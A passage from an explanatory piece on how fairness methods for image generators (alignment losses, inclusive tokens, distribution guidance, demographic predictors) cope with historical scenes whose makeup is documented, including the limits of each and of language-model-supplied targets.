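and pushes any woman in the batch toward a man. The similarity loss alone would preserve whatever the original model draws, including its mistakes. The alignment loss also considers only the largest face in each image, so it could leave a woman in the back row of signers. And the developer can list only a small fraction of the historical subjects that users might request.

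With inclusive tokens, an operator can change the proportions for each request or leave the tokens out. But tokens learned from modern celebrity photographs could still give a medieval knight modern hair or make-up.

Distribution guidance accepts a new target for each batch, but its chi-square distance is undefined for a target of 100% men, because the formula divides by r(1 − r), which is zero when the target share r is 1. At 99.9%, the same deviation from the target produces a gradient about 250 times as strong as at 50%, so the operator would have to lower the guidance strength or choose another distance. Switching guidance off would be simpler for a group whose makeup is documented, unless the original model depicts that makeup incorrectly.

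The predictor might also struggle with historical images, because Parihar and colleagues trained their Stable Diffusion predictor on images from prompts that began "a photo of". When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked for scenes from the 17th century, 93% of SDXL's images looked like engravings, and most of the images from Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell looked like paintings.

In token and guidance methods, a language model could look up the historical subject and supply the target demographic mix, much as it supplies facts in Wan and colleagues' remedy. It would have to return a share for each attribute and indicate when the records are too sparse to provide one. About 7% of the DoFaiR labels that people checked were wrong, so a system that set its targets this way would sometimes enforce a mix that contradicts the history.
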